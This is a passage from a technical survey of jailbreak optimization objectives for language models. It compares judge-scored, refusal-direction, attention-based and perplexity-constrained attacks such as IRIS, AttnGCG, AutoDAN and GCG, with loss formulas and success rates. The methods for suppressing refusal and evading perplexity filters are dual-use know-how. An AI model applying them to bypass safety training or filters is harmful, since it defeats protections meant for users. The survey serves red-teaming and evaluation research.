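The dash for Ministral marks a setting that Xu, Wang and colleagues didn't run, because one response was already enough. The dash for REINFORCE-GCG on Llama 3.1 replaces the paper's reported average of 50.6%. That average and the four figures behind it look like a copying error, because they are identical to the paper's results for another attack, UDora.

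In the remaining rows, REINFORCE-GCG did better than GCG four times and tied once. OPUR with one response per step had no consistent advantage over REINFORCE-GCG. With three responses per step, OPUR did better in every row where both have results, by two tasks in 100 on InjecAgent and by 12 and 18 tasks in 60 on WebShop. Most of OPUR's lead therefore comes from optimizing one suffix against several of the agent's own responses, not from replacing the judge with a likelihood target.

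The comparison is weaker evidence about REINFORCE-GCG than it seems, because Xu, Wang and colleagues don't specify which reward they gave it. If the reward was 1 for the target action and 0 for anything else, the search would almost never have received a 1 on WebShop, where GCG's success rate is close to zero. It would have relied on the seed for most of its steps.

### Sending gradients through the judge

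REINFORCE uses only the judge's scores. When the judge is a neural network and the attacker has its weights, the attacker can also compute how the score would change if the answer changed slightly. But the answer consists of discrete tokens, and a gradient can't pass through the choice of a token.

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) removed this obstacle in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*. As Geisler and colleagues describe the method, it relaxes the model's output with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the token scores and then produces a weighted blend of tokens that is close to a single token. The judge scores this blended answer. Because every step is smooth, the gradient of the score can be computed back through the judge and the attacked model to the prompt, which is also a blend of tokens.

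This shows which words in the answer to change and in which direction, whereas REINFORCE only compares the scores of whole answers. However, the judge must score blends of tokens that no model would output, and those scores may not hold for the nearest real text. The attacker also needs the judge's weights, and the judge must be able to take the attacked model's tokens as input.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, divide the problem into two parts. The quantity they want to raise is the probability, according to a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3, that the model's answer is unsafe. They start from the model's current answer, represented by a vector of scores z over the classifier's vocabulary at each position, and adjust z to lower

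− log S(z) + λ [1 − cos(e(z₀), e(z))],

where S(z) is the classifier's probability of "unsafe", z₀ represents the current answer, e turns either one into an embedding, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term makes the answer less safe. The second keeps it close in meaning to what the model already writes, on the theory that the model can more easily be brought to write something similar.

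The attack then translates this change into the attacked model's vocabulary and adjusts the suffix until the model's token scores match the altered ones as closely as possible. It repeats both parts until the model gives an unsafe answer.

Despite its name, the method does have a target in each round, but nobody writes it in advance. Like OPUR and the retained answer in REINFORCE-GCG, it starts from the model's own text, but it edits that text with the classifier's gradient instead of waiting for the model to produce a harmful sample. That could help most at the start of an attack, when such samples are rarest. Following a classifier's gradient is also the standard way to fool it, so Huang and colleagues regularly convert z back into ordinary text and check that the classifier still calls it unsafe. Even then, "unsafe" is a looser standard than fulfilling the request, since only the closeness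 term ties the answer to the original subject.

Huang and colleagues report an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench after 100 steps. On Llama 3, they report 96% for their attack and 39% for GCG with the same number of steps. These figures can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the search method also differs: their attack optimizes a continuous suffix, while GCG swaps tokens. In addition, 100 steps is a fifth of the usual number for GCG. Huang and colleagues also describe their attack as the first gradient-based one with a non-textual objective, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier work by Wichers, Denison and Beirami.

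### Training an attacker is a different method

REINFORCE comes from reinforcement learning, which many other jailbreak attacks also use. Most of those train a second language model to write the prompts. The attacked model answers each prompt, a judge scores the answer, and the second model's weights are updated based on the score. Geisler and colleagues place these attacks in a separate category from their own, REINFORCE-GCG, which has no second model to train. REINFORCE-GCG improves the attacked model's own behaviour, as scored by the judge, by changing only the 20-token suffix while the model's weights stay fixed.

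A failure by a trained attacker can mean something different from a failed search, even if both use the same judge and scores. A trained attacker can write a prompt for a new request without another search, but its success depends on what it has learned to write. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker model's safety training may stop it from producing the prompt at all. A low success rate could then reflect the attacker's refusals as much as the target's robustness.

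## Experiments that use the model's internal representations as the objective

When the model refuses every prompt, judge scores barely guide the search because they are all close to zero. The model's internal state still differs between refused prompts, so a loss computed from that state can rank them. This loss requires no target string or generated answer. If the attacker measures the part of the state that produces the refusal, the loss may also be more closely tied to the cause of the refusal than a loss based on an opening phrase.

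Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes that more strongly dominated the last token before the answer in Gemma 2 2B tended to work on a larger share of other requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was 0.55 at the most informative layer. The relationship persisted when they took the internal measurement only from prompts that the model had refused.

### The refusal direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The last token before the answer matters most here because the model uses that token's activations to predict the first token of its answer.

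Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a single direction among these numbers that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They computed one such difference for every layer and each formatting token between the instruction and the answer, then kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in validation tests without changing much else.

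Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 5) and (5, 5), with a mean of (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the direction in any prompt is the dot product of the prompt's activations and the unit direction. A new request at (5, 4) has a strength of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, close to the harmful average of 6.4. If a suffix moves it to (2, 1), the strength falls to 2.0, close to the harmless average of 1.4.

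Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal by editing the activations of 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They removed the component along the direction at every layer and token. In the example, this turns (5, 4) into (1.28, −0.96), which has a strength of zero. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

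Arditi and colleagues also tested an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B by appending either the suffix or random text of the same length to 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction stayed strong with random text but dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. This test covered one suffix on one model, but it suggested that the search could use lowering the direction's strength as its objective.

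### Adding an internal term to the loss

Most attacks of this kind keep the target and add a term to its loss:

L(s) = − log p(t | q, s) + λ D(s),

where D(s) is a quantity computed from activations or attention at chosen layers, and lower values are better for the attacker. With λ at zero, this is ordinary GCG. A larger λ lets the search accept a less likely target in exchange for a better internal state. Suppose a swap raises the target's loss from 2.0 to 2.4 and lowers D from 3.0 to 1.5. With a λ of 0.5, the total falls by 0.35, so the new prompt ranks above the old one. With a λ of 0.2, the total rises by 0.1 and the order reverses.

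The target keeps the attack on topic, because it restates the request and D usually doesn't depend on what the answer is about. If λ is too large, the target no longer constrains the search. The two terms also have unrelated units, so attackers have to tune λ by experiment.

### Suppressing the refusal direction

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) built an attack called IRIS directly on the refusal direction in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. Its loss is

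L(s) = − (1 − β) log p(t | q, s) + β Σ (r · h)², summed over the layers,

where r is now the unit refusal direction, h is the last input token's activations at each layer, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Because of the square, the second term is lowest when the strength is exactly zero, as it is after the edit that Arditi and colleagues made. In the two-number example, harmless requests have an average strength of 1.4, so this term would keep pushing after the prompt had come to resemble a harmless one.

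IRIS also changes the target. It removes the refusal direction from the model and uses the modified model's answer to the request as t, which is a small step towards distillation from a modified model. IRIS therefore differs from GCG in two ways, but Huang, Shah and colleagues report enough results to separate their effects. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 3 8B, judged by the classifier Llama Guard 2, GCG succeeded on 2%. Adding the refusal term with a β of 0.5, while keeping the usual "Sure, here is" target, raised the success rate to 50%. A β of 0.75 gave 56%, and the best configuration, which used the new target, reached 58%. The new target therefore added at most eight percentage points, or four requests, and the refusal term accounted for nearly all of the gain.

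Among weights from 0 to 1 on the refusal term, 0.75 worked best. A weight of 1 removes the target from the loss, so the refusal term worked better with a target than without one.

The size of the gain is less certain because the baseline is unusually low. On the same model, ordinary GCG reached 16% in the AdvPrefix experiments and 35% in those of Geisler and colleagues, who used different requests and judges. Changing only the target also raised GCG to 70% in both studies. IRIS's 58% is good evidence that suppressing refusal helps, but it doesn't show that an internal term is better than a well-chosen target.

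Huang, Shah and colleagues designed IRIS after testing each of 50 GCG suffixes on all 50 requests and finding that, on average, a suffix did better across the whole set than on the request it was optimized for. The best single suffix raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 34% to 88%, and on Llama 3 from 2% to 18%. Picking the best of 50 benefits from luck, and results did vary widely between random seeds, but luck can't explain why the average suffix also did better. Huang, Shah and colleagues suggest that the target-likelihood loss for a given request is hard to optimize, and that the suffixes that generalize do so by disabling refusal in general.

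They therefore expected IRIS suffixes to transfer. They optimized suffixes on Llama 3, picked the best one, and tested it on models whose weights they didn't have, making one attempt at each of 50 new AdvBench requests. They also combined IRIS with Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which evolves a hand-written prompt and is unrelated to Zhu's attack of the same name.

| Attacked model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN (Liu) | AutoDAN (Liu) with IRIS |
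|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |

IRIS improved both searches on all four of these models. On o3-mini, a reasoning model, it raised AutoDAN's success rate from 28% to 66%. But on a version of Mistral 7B defended with circuit breakers, it lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 56%. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the new target and the refusal term. The advantage also shrinks when the attacker can try all 50 suffixes on each request. In that setting, SCAV, an earlier attack based on concept activation vectors, succeeded on 80% of requests to o3-mini, and IRIS succeeded on 78%.

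The judge may have understated these results. IRIS sometimes made models answer in code or another language, and Huang, Shah and colleagues found that automated judges missed harmful answers produced by IRIS two to three times as often as those produced by older attacks.

### Drawing attention to the suffix

Attention lets a token's representation take in information from earlier tokens. Each attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, divides a total weight of one among those tokens, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In the Qwen test by Arditi and colleagues, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally put their weight on the harmful request, but they shifted it to the adversarial suffix when one was added.

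Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) designed the *AttnGCG* loss to reward attention to the suffix. It subtracts a multiple of the average attention that the target's tokens give to the suffix in the model's last layer. They had noticed that this attention rose along with the success rate during GCG runs on Llama 2 7B. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost anything the search changes steadily will rise with success. The better test was to add the attention term to GCG and keep the other settings the same.

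Ben-Tov and colleagues measured attention at a different place, the formatting tokens before the answer. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request, and copied the attention output at these tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Their objective term therefore rewards attention from these tokens to the suffix, summed over all but the first and last tenth of the layers. They optimized each suffix on one request and measured how often it worked on others.

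| Source | Models | Requests tested | GCG | GCG with attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average of seven | The request used in the search | 64.3% | 70.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of seven | 100 new ones, after a search on 25 | 80.3% | 91.7% |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | New ones, after a search on one | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | New ones, after a search on one | 2.1% | 9.5% |
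| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | New ones, after a search on one | 35.1% | 38.6% |

Wang and colleagues used 100 requests per model to test attacks on the same request used in the search. The gains ranged from 1 point on Mistral 7B to 12 on Gemma 7B. Most of these gains could individually be due to chance, but there was a gain on all seven models, which would happen about once in 128 times if each result were a coin toss.

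The attention term helped more when one suffix had to work on many requests. This fits the idea that the term weakens refusal in general, while the target's likelihood depends on the particular request. Transfer to closed models improved less, from an average of 42.7% to 45.5%, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash both attacks stayed at or below 1%.

Wang and colleagues also found signs that the attention term affects the response beyond its opening. On the two Gemma models, ordinary GCG's success rate was 23.5 points higher when measured by the absence of refusal phrases than when judged by GPT-4, because many answers avoided those phrases without fulfilling the request. Adding the attention term narrowed this gap to 15.5 points.

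Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran a control that kept GCG's loss unchanged but started the search from hand-written jailbreak text, which already dominates the formatting tokens, instead of the default suffix. In most cases, this improved generalization about as much as the attention term did. This complicates the case for the objective, since the internal state may matter without being part of the loss. Wu and colleagues describe CRI, an attack that uses directions in activation space to choose GCG's starting point. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which attacks defences against instructions hidden in an agent's input, also uses attention to prepare a starting point. It draws attention to the attacker's readable instruction rather than to the suffix, since a GCG suffix is usually gibberish.

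### Dropping the target text

Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) remove the target from the loss altogether. Their method, described in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, is called subspace rerouting. It divides the activations at a layer into a region typical of requests the model refuses and a region typical of requests it accepts, and searches for a suffix that moves the prompt from one to the other. The loss is a weighted sum of distances from the accepted region:

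L(s) = Σ αₖ dₖ(s), summed over the chosen layers k.

They tried three ways of defining that distance:

- A probe, which is a small linear classifier trained on pairs of harmful and harmless requests, estimates the probability that the request is harmful. The loss lowers this probability.
- The steering version sets a desired strength for the refusal direction and penalizes the distance from it.
- The attention version picks the heads most responsible for refusal and draws their attention away from the harmful words.

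Winninger and colleagues found that the probe's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction, so the first two versions had almost the same objective. The attention version worked less well and needed three or four heads at once to reach a reasonable success rate.

The search is a variant of GCG. It can stop each pass at the deepest layer used in the loss, which skips the computation in later layers. Winninger and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 95% on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 within minutes or seconds, whereas they report that GCG needed hours and often failed. The models were small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but the results show that a search can find successful prompts without reference to the output text.

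LARGO, a 2025 attack by Li and colleagues, searches over the model's internal representations but keeps much the same objective. According to Wu and colleagues, the goal is still a compliance-style target. LARGO uses gradients to optimize a continuous vector inside the model, then turns that vector into text. Because the vector doesn't have to correspond to any tokens, the search can move in small steps, much as PGD does with its mixtures. A better vector helps only if the text derived from it has the same effect on the model.

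### Less refusal without more harm

A term that suppresses refusal doesn't ensure a harmful answer. Like DSN's penalty on refusals, it has few refusals to suppress on a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which rarely refused outright under ordinary GCG but usually gave harmless answers.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares how often an attack avoids a refusal with how often it gets a harmful answer. It optimizes a single suffix to steer a model away from refusal on 22 requests at once, then checks the answers for refusal phrases and scores them with HarmBench's classifier.

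| Model | Requests | Answers without refusal phrases | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Used in the search | 95.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | New | 63.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Used in the search | 100% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | New | 100% | 59.1% |

Refusals almost disappeared on the requests used in the search, but fewer than half of the answers were harmful. Each request accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the differences between rows are uncertain, but the gap between the last two columns is large in every row. The suffixes transferred poorly to larger models. The Gemma suffix produced no harmful answers on Gemma 2 9B, and the Qwen suffix produced them for 9.1% of requests on Qwen3 4B.

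Winninger and colleagues saw the same failure in their attack. Many of their suffixes led a model to discuss bombs and then write a Python class named "Bomb". They blame the data used to build the probe, which contained many hacking requests and few of other kinds. The probe still counts such a suffix as a success because it classifies the model's internal representation of the request as harmless.

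Attention can also be a misleading objective. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Liu's AutoDAN drew far more attention away from the request than AttnGCG, but succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 58% for AttnGCG. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may write something irrelevant if its attention to the request is too low, so they rely on the target's loss to prevent this.

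Experiments that edit the model's weights address this objection. Arditi and colleagues changed the weights of several models so that the models could no longer represent the refusal direction, then tested them on 159 HarmBench requests. Without any optimized prompt, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of the requests. Llama 2 7B did so for 80% without its default system prompt, but only 23% with it. Removing the direction was enough to get harmful answers in most of these settings, so the direction is more than a by-product of refusing.

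*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a narrower test in the opposite direction. It takes a proposition that a model refuses to act on and rewrites it as a question followed by an affirmation, which keeps the original meaning. In 13 selected cases, the model no longer refused the rewritten version, although its activations at one layer still differed from those for the original. Adding that difference back to the activations made the model refuse again in 12 of the 13 cases.

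These interventions show that the internal state affects refusal, but a suffix can't change that state as precisely. Editing the weights removes the direction from every token, including those the model generates, without changing the request. IRIS penalizes the direction only at the last token of the prompt, so it could return once the model starts answering. A suffix also becomes part of what the model reads, so it can reduce the direction's strength either by weakening the link between a harmful request and refusal, as the attacker wants, or by making the request seem to be about something harmless.

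The method for computing the direction doesn't distinguish these cases, because harmful and harmless requests differ both in content and in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also note a conflict with earlier work by Zou and others, who found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as some later research suggests. An attack would then do best to suppress refusal and leave the model's understanding of the request intact.

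A single refusal direction may also be too narrow an objective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ, with safety refusals more similar to one another than to refusals based on the model's limited abilities. Steering along any of these directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place. A search could therefore reduce the activation along one direction to zero while the model still refuses because of the other components.

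Internal terms are thus also proxies. None of those tested here is a consistent objective, because each can improve while the answers become less harmful. Their advantage is that they fail differently from the affirmative target, whose likelihood measures only the opening of the answer. An internal term measures part of the state that produces the rest, although it doesn't measure what the answer contains. This would explain why IRIS worked best with both.

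### Access to the model

All of these objectives require the model's weights, or at least software that exposes its activations and can backpropagate through them. GCG also needs gradients, but a random search can optimize target likelihood using only token probabilities, and ECHO's judge-scored search needs only the model's answers. Someone attacking a closed model with an internal objective has to optimize the suffix on an open model and hope it transfers. Finding the direction or training the probe also requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, and gaps in those examples carry over to the attack, as the "Bomb" classes show.

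Someone with the model's weights has little practical need for a suffix, since removing the refusal direction from the model is simpler. But a developer testing its own model already has the weights, and the internal term adds little computation. Ben-Tov and colleagues added theirs to GCG with no extra computation, because the model already computes attention weights on every pass.

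## Experiments that add fluency or perplexity terms

None of the objectives so far measures how readable the prompt is. Almost every sequence of 20 tokens is meaningless, so a search that ignores meaning ends up with gibberish. Readable text is also hard to reach by swapping single tokens, because turning one sensible sentence into another usually takes several changes at once. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *AutoDAN* that changing an early word can alter the meaning of the whole sentence, while changing one pixel barely affects a picture.

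Evaluators may want readable prompts for two reasons. Some defences reject improbable text, which stops ordinary GCG suffixes before they reach the model. Readable attacks also look more like what users write, so they are better evidence of the risk from people who just reword their requests.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of readability is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to the text. For a suffix of n tokens s₁, …, sₙ after the request q, it is

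PPL(s) = exp(− (1/n) Σ log p(sᵢ | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)), summed over the n tokens.

A mean negative log-probability of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model assigned equal probability to ten tokens at each position. A mean of 8 gives a perplexity of about 3,000.

Measured perplexity depends heavily on the model used to measure it and on the text being measured. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 287,884 for GCG's attacks on Vicuna 7B, measured on the suffix with Vicuna 13B. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in a different paper also called *AutoDAN*, report 1,532 for GCG on nominally the same model, measured with GPT-2. A perplexity limit of 10,000 would reject a prompt with the first average and accept one with the second.

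### A penalty or a limit

An attack can add perplexity to the loss as a penalty with weight λ:

L(s) = − log p(t | q, s) + λ log PPL(s).

An attack can instead leave the loss unchanged and consider only prompts whose perplexity is below a fixed limit. Three hypothetical prompts show how the two approaches differ.

| Candidate | Target loss | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
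|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 8.0 | 2,981 | **1.30** | 4.50 | 8.50 |
| H | 1.2 | 5.0 | 148 | 1.70 | **3.70** | 6.20 |
| J | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10 | 3.23 | 4.15 | **5.30** |

Each candidate wins under one of the three weights. With a limit of 1,000 instead of a weight, G is excluded and H beats J on target loss. An evaluator must still choose the limit but, unlike a weight, it can be set from ordinary text, for example so that 99.9% of real prompts pass.

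Tuning the weight can't always reproduce the effect of a limit either. Suppose H's target loss were 2.0. H would beat G only if λ were above 0.5 and J only if λ were below 0.37. No weight would therefore make H the best candidate, although it would still be the best under the limit.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, to the step where GCG chooses among candidates. They optimized each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests, tested it on 25 others, and counted successes by phrase matching. Their filter rejected suffixes with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that also flagged 10% of about 20,000 real user prompts. The last column shows their own attack, which builds readability into the search. Each pair of figures gives the success rate without and with the filter.

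| Model | No suffix | GCG | GCG with penalty | AutoDAN (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4% | 96% / 0% | 87% / 21% | 88% / 88% |
| Guanaco 7B | 28% | 96% / 0% | 87% / 70% | 89% / 89% |
| Pythia 12B | 84% | 100% / 0% | 94% / 79% | 96% / 96% |

The Pythia results are not very informative, because the model answered most requests even without a suffix. On Vicuna, the penalty lowered the attack success rate by nine points when no filter was used, and most suffixes were still too improbable to pass the filter. The penalty did worse on Llama 2 7B, where the penalized attack never succeeded and its suffixes still had an average perplexity of about 16,700.

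### Writing the suffix from left to right

Zhu's AutoDAN writes its suffix one token at a time, as a language model writes text. It scores each candidate x for the next position by

score(x) = w log p(t | q, s, x) + log p(x | q, s),

where s is the suffix so far. The first term is the usual target likelihood, and the second is the probability that x would come next in ordinary text. The attack uses a gradient to make a shortlist, as GCG does, but readability counts at that stage too. A shortlist based on the gradient alone often contains no readable token to choose.

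The balance between the fluency and target terms depends on the token position. After the word "by", many continuations are about equally natural, so the target term determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", the continuation "ing" is so much more probable than any other that the target term rarely changes the choice.

The weight w still strongly affects the results on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge and each suffix optimized on a single request.

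| Attack | ASR on 25 new requests | Average perplexity of suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 11.7% | 338,283 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu), w = 70 | 10.4% | 197 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu), w = 100 | 11.3% | 225 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu), w = 150 | 35.0% | 769 |

Raising w from 100 to 150 tripled the success rate. An evaluator who had stopped at 100, the weight that worked on the other models, would have concluded that Llama 2 resisted readable attacks fairly well. On the requests used in the search, AutoDAN with the highest weight succeeded 31% of the time and GCG 33%. However, GCG's mean and standard deviation are exactly what one success in three runs would give, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better.

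Readable suffixes also transferred better. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 66% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and 29% against GPT-4, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to readability. Low perplexity can't fully explain it, because GCG with a perplexity penalty had far lower perplexity than plain GCG but reached only 12% on GPT-3.5 and 5% on GPT-4. It seems more likely that the suffixes transferred because of their meaning. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or asked for the answer in another language, and other models can follow those instructions too. Such suffixes can also change the request, so an answer that isn't a refusal may be harmless fiction.

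BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), also writes from left to right, but it uses no gradients and has no fluency term. It maintains a small set of prompts, extends each with several tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, and keeps the extended prompts with the lowest loss. The prompts are readable only because of this sampling, which almost never selects an improbable token, even one that would lower the loss. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses the search for another purpose, notes that one pass through the model both scores a candidate and gives the probabilities for its next token. The BEAST paper claims a speed-up of 25 to 65 times over gradient-based attacks.

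### Starting from readable text

Liu's AutoDAN has no fluency term either. It minimizes the same target-likelihood loss as GCG, but with a genetic algorithm that starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt. A language model rewrites that prompt into a varied population. The search then swaps sentences between prompts, favouring prompts with a low loss, and replaces words with near-synonyms from better-scoring prompts. The language model also rewrites prompts further, which adds variety while keeping the text coherent.

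On Llama 2 7B without a system prompt, Liu and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 61% of requests, judged by phrase matching, at a perplexity of 54, while GCG succeeded on 45% at a perplexity of 1,028. The hand-written prompt that their attack starts from succeeded on only 2% by itself, so the search contributed. But a simpler version of the attack succeeded on 27% of requests when it started from a plain instruction and 42% when it started from the hand-written prompt. Part of the attack's strength therefore comes from its starting text, which a developer could learn to block.

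COLD-Attack starts from limits and ends with penalties. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, define the task as finding a text y such that

cᵢ(y) = 1 for every condition i,

where c₁ is 1 if the attack succeeds, c₂ is 1 if the text is fluent, and further conditions can control features such as sentiment. Yes-or-no conditions have no useful gradient, so the attack replaces them with smooth "energy" functions, which are low when a condition is close to holding, and combines these into one objective. GCG's loss supplies the energy for success. The search takes gradient steps with added random noise on continuous token scores, a procedure called Langevin dynamics, and a language model helps turn the result into text.

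Guo and colleagues propose, among other conditions, that a reworded request must keep the meaning of the original. A perplexity term can't enforce this, since a fluent prompt about something harmless also has low perplexity.

In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) add a fluency term and also replace the attack term. Their student-teacher method optimizes the prompt to be fluent and to make the attacked model imitate a modified model, rather than produce one hand-written opening. Changing both terms makes sense for a stronger attack, but we can't tell from the combined success rate how much the fluency term reduces it.

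These designs date from 2023 and 2024, and the models they attacked are older. Work on the evolutionary approach has continued, for example in *ForgeDAN* (2025). *CRaFT* (2026) still uses Liu's AutoDAN as a baseline, but with a population of 16 prompts, a quarter of the number in the comparison below, so the same baseline can vary in strength between papers.

### Five attacks under one limit

Each of these papers chose its own measure of fluency and its own filter, so their results are hard to compare. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) applied the same perplexity limit to five attacks on ten models.

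Their limit comes from a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. For a window of eight tokens w₁, …, w₈, the perplexity is

PPL₂ = (Π 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁))^(1/7), multiplied over the seven neighbouring pairs.

A prompt is admissible if every eight-token window scores below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural-text windows meet. The score is based on counts of token pairs, which is crude, but the limit is the same for every attacked model and takes almost no compute to check. Longer contexts didn't separate natural text from GCG suffixes any better.

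The comparison tests every model on 300 HarmBench requests with Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt, and HarmBench's classifier judges the responses. The attacks include GCG, BEAST, Liu's AutoDAN, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which optimizes a suffix inside a hand-designed prompt, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds. Boreiko and colleagues estimated the compute that each attack used but did not cap it. They first ran the attacks without a perplexity limit, then discarded the finished prompts that exceeded the limit, and finally changed each search to accept only prompts within it.

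| Attack | No limit | Finished prompts filtered | Search adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

These are averages over the ten models. The paper reports an average of 9% for filtered GCG, but its figures for the individual models average about 1%.

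Filtering the finished prompts moves the two strongest attacks to the bottom of the ranking and the three that produce readable text to the top. The original order returns when each search accounts for the limit. The filtered column therefore measures how badly an attack does against a defence it wasn't designed for, as does the 0% for GCG in Zhu's experiment.

The adapted prompts are not readable. On Llama 2 7B, the median bigram perplexity of the random search's suffixes fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit. Their perplexity under Llama 2 was still about 56,000. Most of the tokens are now fragments of ordinary English, but in no sensible order. The search isn't rewarded for lowering perplexity further once it meets a hard limit, so this limit rules out the most improbable text without requiring fluency.

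The comparison is also better evidence about whole attacks than about objectives. Random search gets much of its strength from the hand-designed prompt around the request, and the compute estimates leave out the work of writing that prompt. BEAST examined about 9,000 candidates per request, while GCG can examine up to 256,000. GCG and random search lead, so readable attacks aren't the strongest under this limit, but the results don't show how many points, if any, an attack loses because of readability itself.

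On Gemma 7B, the limit made little difference to random search, which had a success rate of only 46% without it and 45% with it, although Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100% on the same model in their own setting. Boreiko and colleagues found that the search quickly met its objective of making the target token likely, but the model often refused immediately afterwards. This happened only with the safety system prompt.

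### Low success under a limit

A perplexity limit narrows the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The limit only removes candidate prompts, so a perfect search can do no better with it than without it against the same model. A drop in attack success rate (ASR) after adding a fluency term is therefore not evidence that the model is safer. A high ASR under the limit is informative, because those prompts also work without the limit.

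In practice, a search may also miss admissible prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapted versions of AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST succeeded on between 2% and 6% of requests, while adapted random search succeeded on 96% under the same limit. An evaluator who ran only the first three would have called the model robust to readable attacks, and perhaps to any attack that passes the filter.

Even the models' safety ranking depends on the attack. Adapted GCG succeeded on 24% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 7% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, while adapted random search succeeded on 63% and 96%, respectively.

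Boreiko and colleagues also compared their limit with one based on the attacked model's own perplexity, using 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. The random search succeeded on 62% of them under both limits, but needed about four and a half times as much compute under the second. With a compute budget between those two amounts, the second limit would have seemed to protect the model better, although it only slowed the search.

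When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the threshold until only 95% of natural text passed, success on Llama 2 fell, and it was hard to get random search above 25%. But the prompts found under stricter limits transferred well to most of the larger models they tried, including several versions of GPT. The researchers take this as a sign that current searches don't find the best attack possible under the limit.

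The target can also limit a readable attack. Llama 3 lost most of its resistance to Zhu's AutoDAN when the target was selected using AdvPrefix, with the readability requirement still in place.

For a provider that runs a perplexity filter, the narrower threat model is the right one, and lowering the success rate of adapted attacks protects the system as a whole. But the filter disadvantages some users. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones, but none in Chinese or Korean. The rejected German and Finnish translations were ordinary readable text, but their token pairs were rare in a mostly English collection.

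## Sampling studies: one greedy answer against many sampled answers

Different objectives concern different features of the distribution of answers to a prompt. The affirmative target is meant to change the greedy answer, while expected harmfulness is the mean score over the whole distribution. An attacker who can sample many answers needs only one harmful answer from the tail.

These features can rank prompts in three different ways. Suppose each of these invented prompts has only two possible answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.

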